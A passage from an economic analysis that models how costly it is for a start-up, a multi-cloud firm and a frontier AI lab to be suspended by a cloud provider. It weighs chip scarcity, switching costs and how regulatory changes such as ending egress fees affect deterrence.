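Labs disclose little about the time and cost of such moves, so the model has to rely on an assumption. Both may be falling. The CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce the engineering effort of switching "at least to a degree", although it was referring to business applications, not training runs. A lab that already uses several kinds of chip, as Anthropic does, has already done much of the work required to move.

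Finding capacity is likely to take longest. A small company can rent eight chips from another provider the same day if any are free. A lab that has lost 50,000 linked chips must find another provider with a similar block free, or else wait for a tenant to leave or a new data centre to open.

### How scarce the chips are

By most accounts, advanced chips were still scarce in late 2026. Anthropic expects demand to keep exceeding supply, Musk says Google wants more of SpaceX's capacity, and SpaceX told the SEC that it could easily redeploy the chips Anthropic rents. Anthropic and SpaceX both have reasons to describe the market this way, since Anthropic is explaining to investors why it has promised to spend so much and SpaceX gains from appearing not to need any particular tenant.

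Order backlogs are a poor measure of scarcity. They show how much customers have committed to buy over several years, but not how soon a provider could lease a vacated cluster to another customer. OpenAI accounted for nearly half of Microsoft's backlog in January 2026. That share would disappear if Microsoft lost OpenAI, so it isn't evidence that other customers are waiting for capacity.

Hourly rental prices would be more informative, because they rise when many customers compete for the same machines. But advertised prices mostly apply to small rentals. A start-up could pay a high hourly price for eight chips in a month when nobody wanted to take over a rental of 100,000.

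In its 2025 decision, the CMA found that only a small number of customers, mainly AI developers, rented AI chips as infrastructure, and that this service was not a substitute for ordinary cloud computing. A provider therefore can't fill an empty AI cluster with websites and payroll systems. It needs another AI developer, and perhaps only a handful could take a very large cluster whole. It could also divide the cluster among smaller customers, but that would take longer and might bring in less rent.

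The effects of a shortage therefore depend on how many chips the customer rents. If the provider evicts a customer renting 100 chips, someone on its waiting list will probably take them within days, and the customer may find 100 chips elsewhere fairly soon. If it evicts a lab renting 100,000, the lab may need many months to replace them, and the provider's loss depends on whether one of a few competing labs wants them. SpaceX could be right that someone would want them, but it has not had to prove this.

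### Three customers compared

The next table applies the earlier model to a start-up that uses one cloud, a firm that uses two, and a frontier lab that uses several. The two-cloud firm spends $500,000 a month, 70% of it with its main provider, which fits the CMA's finding that large customers tend to concentrate their spending even when they use several clouds. In each case, the provider in the first row ends the service. It detects one breach in five and makes a margin of 30%.

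| | Start-up | Firm | Frontier lab | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly bill with the provider | $20,000 | $350,000 | $1 billion | Assumed |
| Fee for moving data | $24,000 | $420,000 | $400,000 | CMA's highest average for the start-up and firm; assumed for the lab |
| Other moving costs | $100,000 | $600,000 | $200 million | Assumed |
| Surplus lost each month | $50,000 | $700,000 | $1 billion | Assumed |
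| Months until the customer finds a replacement (*T*) | 1 | 2 | 6 | Assumed |
| Customer's loss (*L*) | $174,000 | $2.4 million | $6.1 billion | Calculated |
| Chance that the provider acts (*a*) | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.1 | Assumed |
| Expected penalty | $33,000 | $386,000 | $121 million | Calculated |
| Penalty as a multiple of the monthly bill | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.12 | Calculated |
| Provider's lost margin | $6,000 | $105,000 | $300 million to $3.4 billion | Calculated for one month to relet, or up to 12 for the lab |

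Only the fees for the start-up and the firm are based on measurements, and they are among the least important figures in the table. The CMA's switching rate does not appear because it results from these costs. The results therefore show how the inputs interact but don't predict how any real customer will behave.

The start-up faces the largest penalty relative to its bill. Moving would cost it several months' worth of payments, while the provider would lose only $6,000 by dropping it. A breach that brings in less than $33,000 isn't worth the risk to the start-up.

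The firm can recover in two months because a second cloud already holds some of its systems. If it had bought everything from one provider, needed six months to rebuild and spent $1.5 million on engineering, it would lose about $8 million. Its expected penalty would be about $1.3 million, more than three times as high as with two clouds. The firm may have given up some discounts and staff time to use a second cloud, but doing so has greatly reduced the harm that either provider can do to it.

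The lab would lose more than $6 billion if suspended, but its expected penalty is only an eighth of one month's bill because the provider is so unlikely to act. The probability of 0.1 is a guess, as there is no public case of a provider suspending a frontier lab for misuse. If it were 0.5, the expected penalty would rise to about $605 million. Doubling the lab's other moving costs would add only $4 million, while finding new chips in three months instead of six would cut the penalty roughly in half, to $63 million. The provider's willingness to act and the supply of chips therefore affect the penalty much more than the cost of moving software and data.

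The last row also shows how sensitive the result is to SpaceX's claim about redeployment. If a provider could relet the lab's cluster in a month, ending the service would be worthwhile if the breach did the provider more than $301 million of harm. If reletting took a year, the harm would have to exceed $3.4 billion. Neither figure includes lost sales of the lab's models or a fall in the value of the provider's shares in the lab.

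### Easier switching and weaker sanctions

Regulators want customers to be able to switch providers, and the CMA mentions protection against the failure of a single provider as one benefit. Being able to switch also protects customers against suspension, whether the suspension was a mistake or the customer broke the rules. Railway spread its databases across several systems after Google mistakenly suspended it, to protect itself if that happened again.

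Abolishing egress fees makes little difference to deterrence. If the waiver also covered customers whose accounts the provider had closed, the start-up's loss would fall by $24,000 and its expected penalty would fall from about $33,000 to $28,500. Only customers whose gain from a breach lies between those two amounts would change their behaviour. If a provider had 10,000 customers like this start-up and wrongly cut off 1% of them in a year, the waiver would save those 100 customers a total of $2.4 million.

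Common technical standards could have a much larger effect. If the start-up could move for $20,000, with no fee, and be running again in a week, it would lose only about $32,500. Its expected penalty would be about $6,200, less than a fifth of the original. Even a provider that detected and punished every breach could not restore the original expected penalty, because the start-up's total loss would be smaller than that. Providers would need another sanction, such as a deposit, or would have to tell each other about confirmed fraud.

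If customers could move easily, the provider would get some compensation, because it could fill vacant machines with its rivals' customers instead of waiting for the market to grow. Its mistakes would also do less damage, so it might suspend suspected offenders sooner. But in the example it already acts against nearly every start-up it catches, so suspending more readily could add very little to the penalty for start-ups. It would matter more for the firm, because the provider still takes no action on one in five of the firm's detected breaches.

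For frontier labs, the new rules hardly change the threat in either direction. They make moving data cheaper and may eventually make it easier to connect different clouds, but they don't increase the supply of chips. A new data centre would do far more than the end of egress fees to free a lab from its provider. If a competing cloud owned the data centre, the lab's old provider would also face one more rival when looking for its next tenant.
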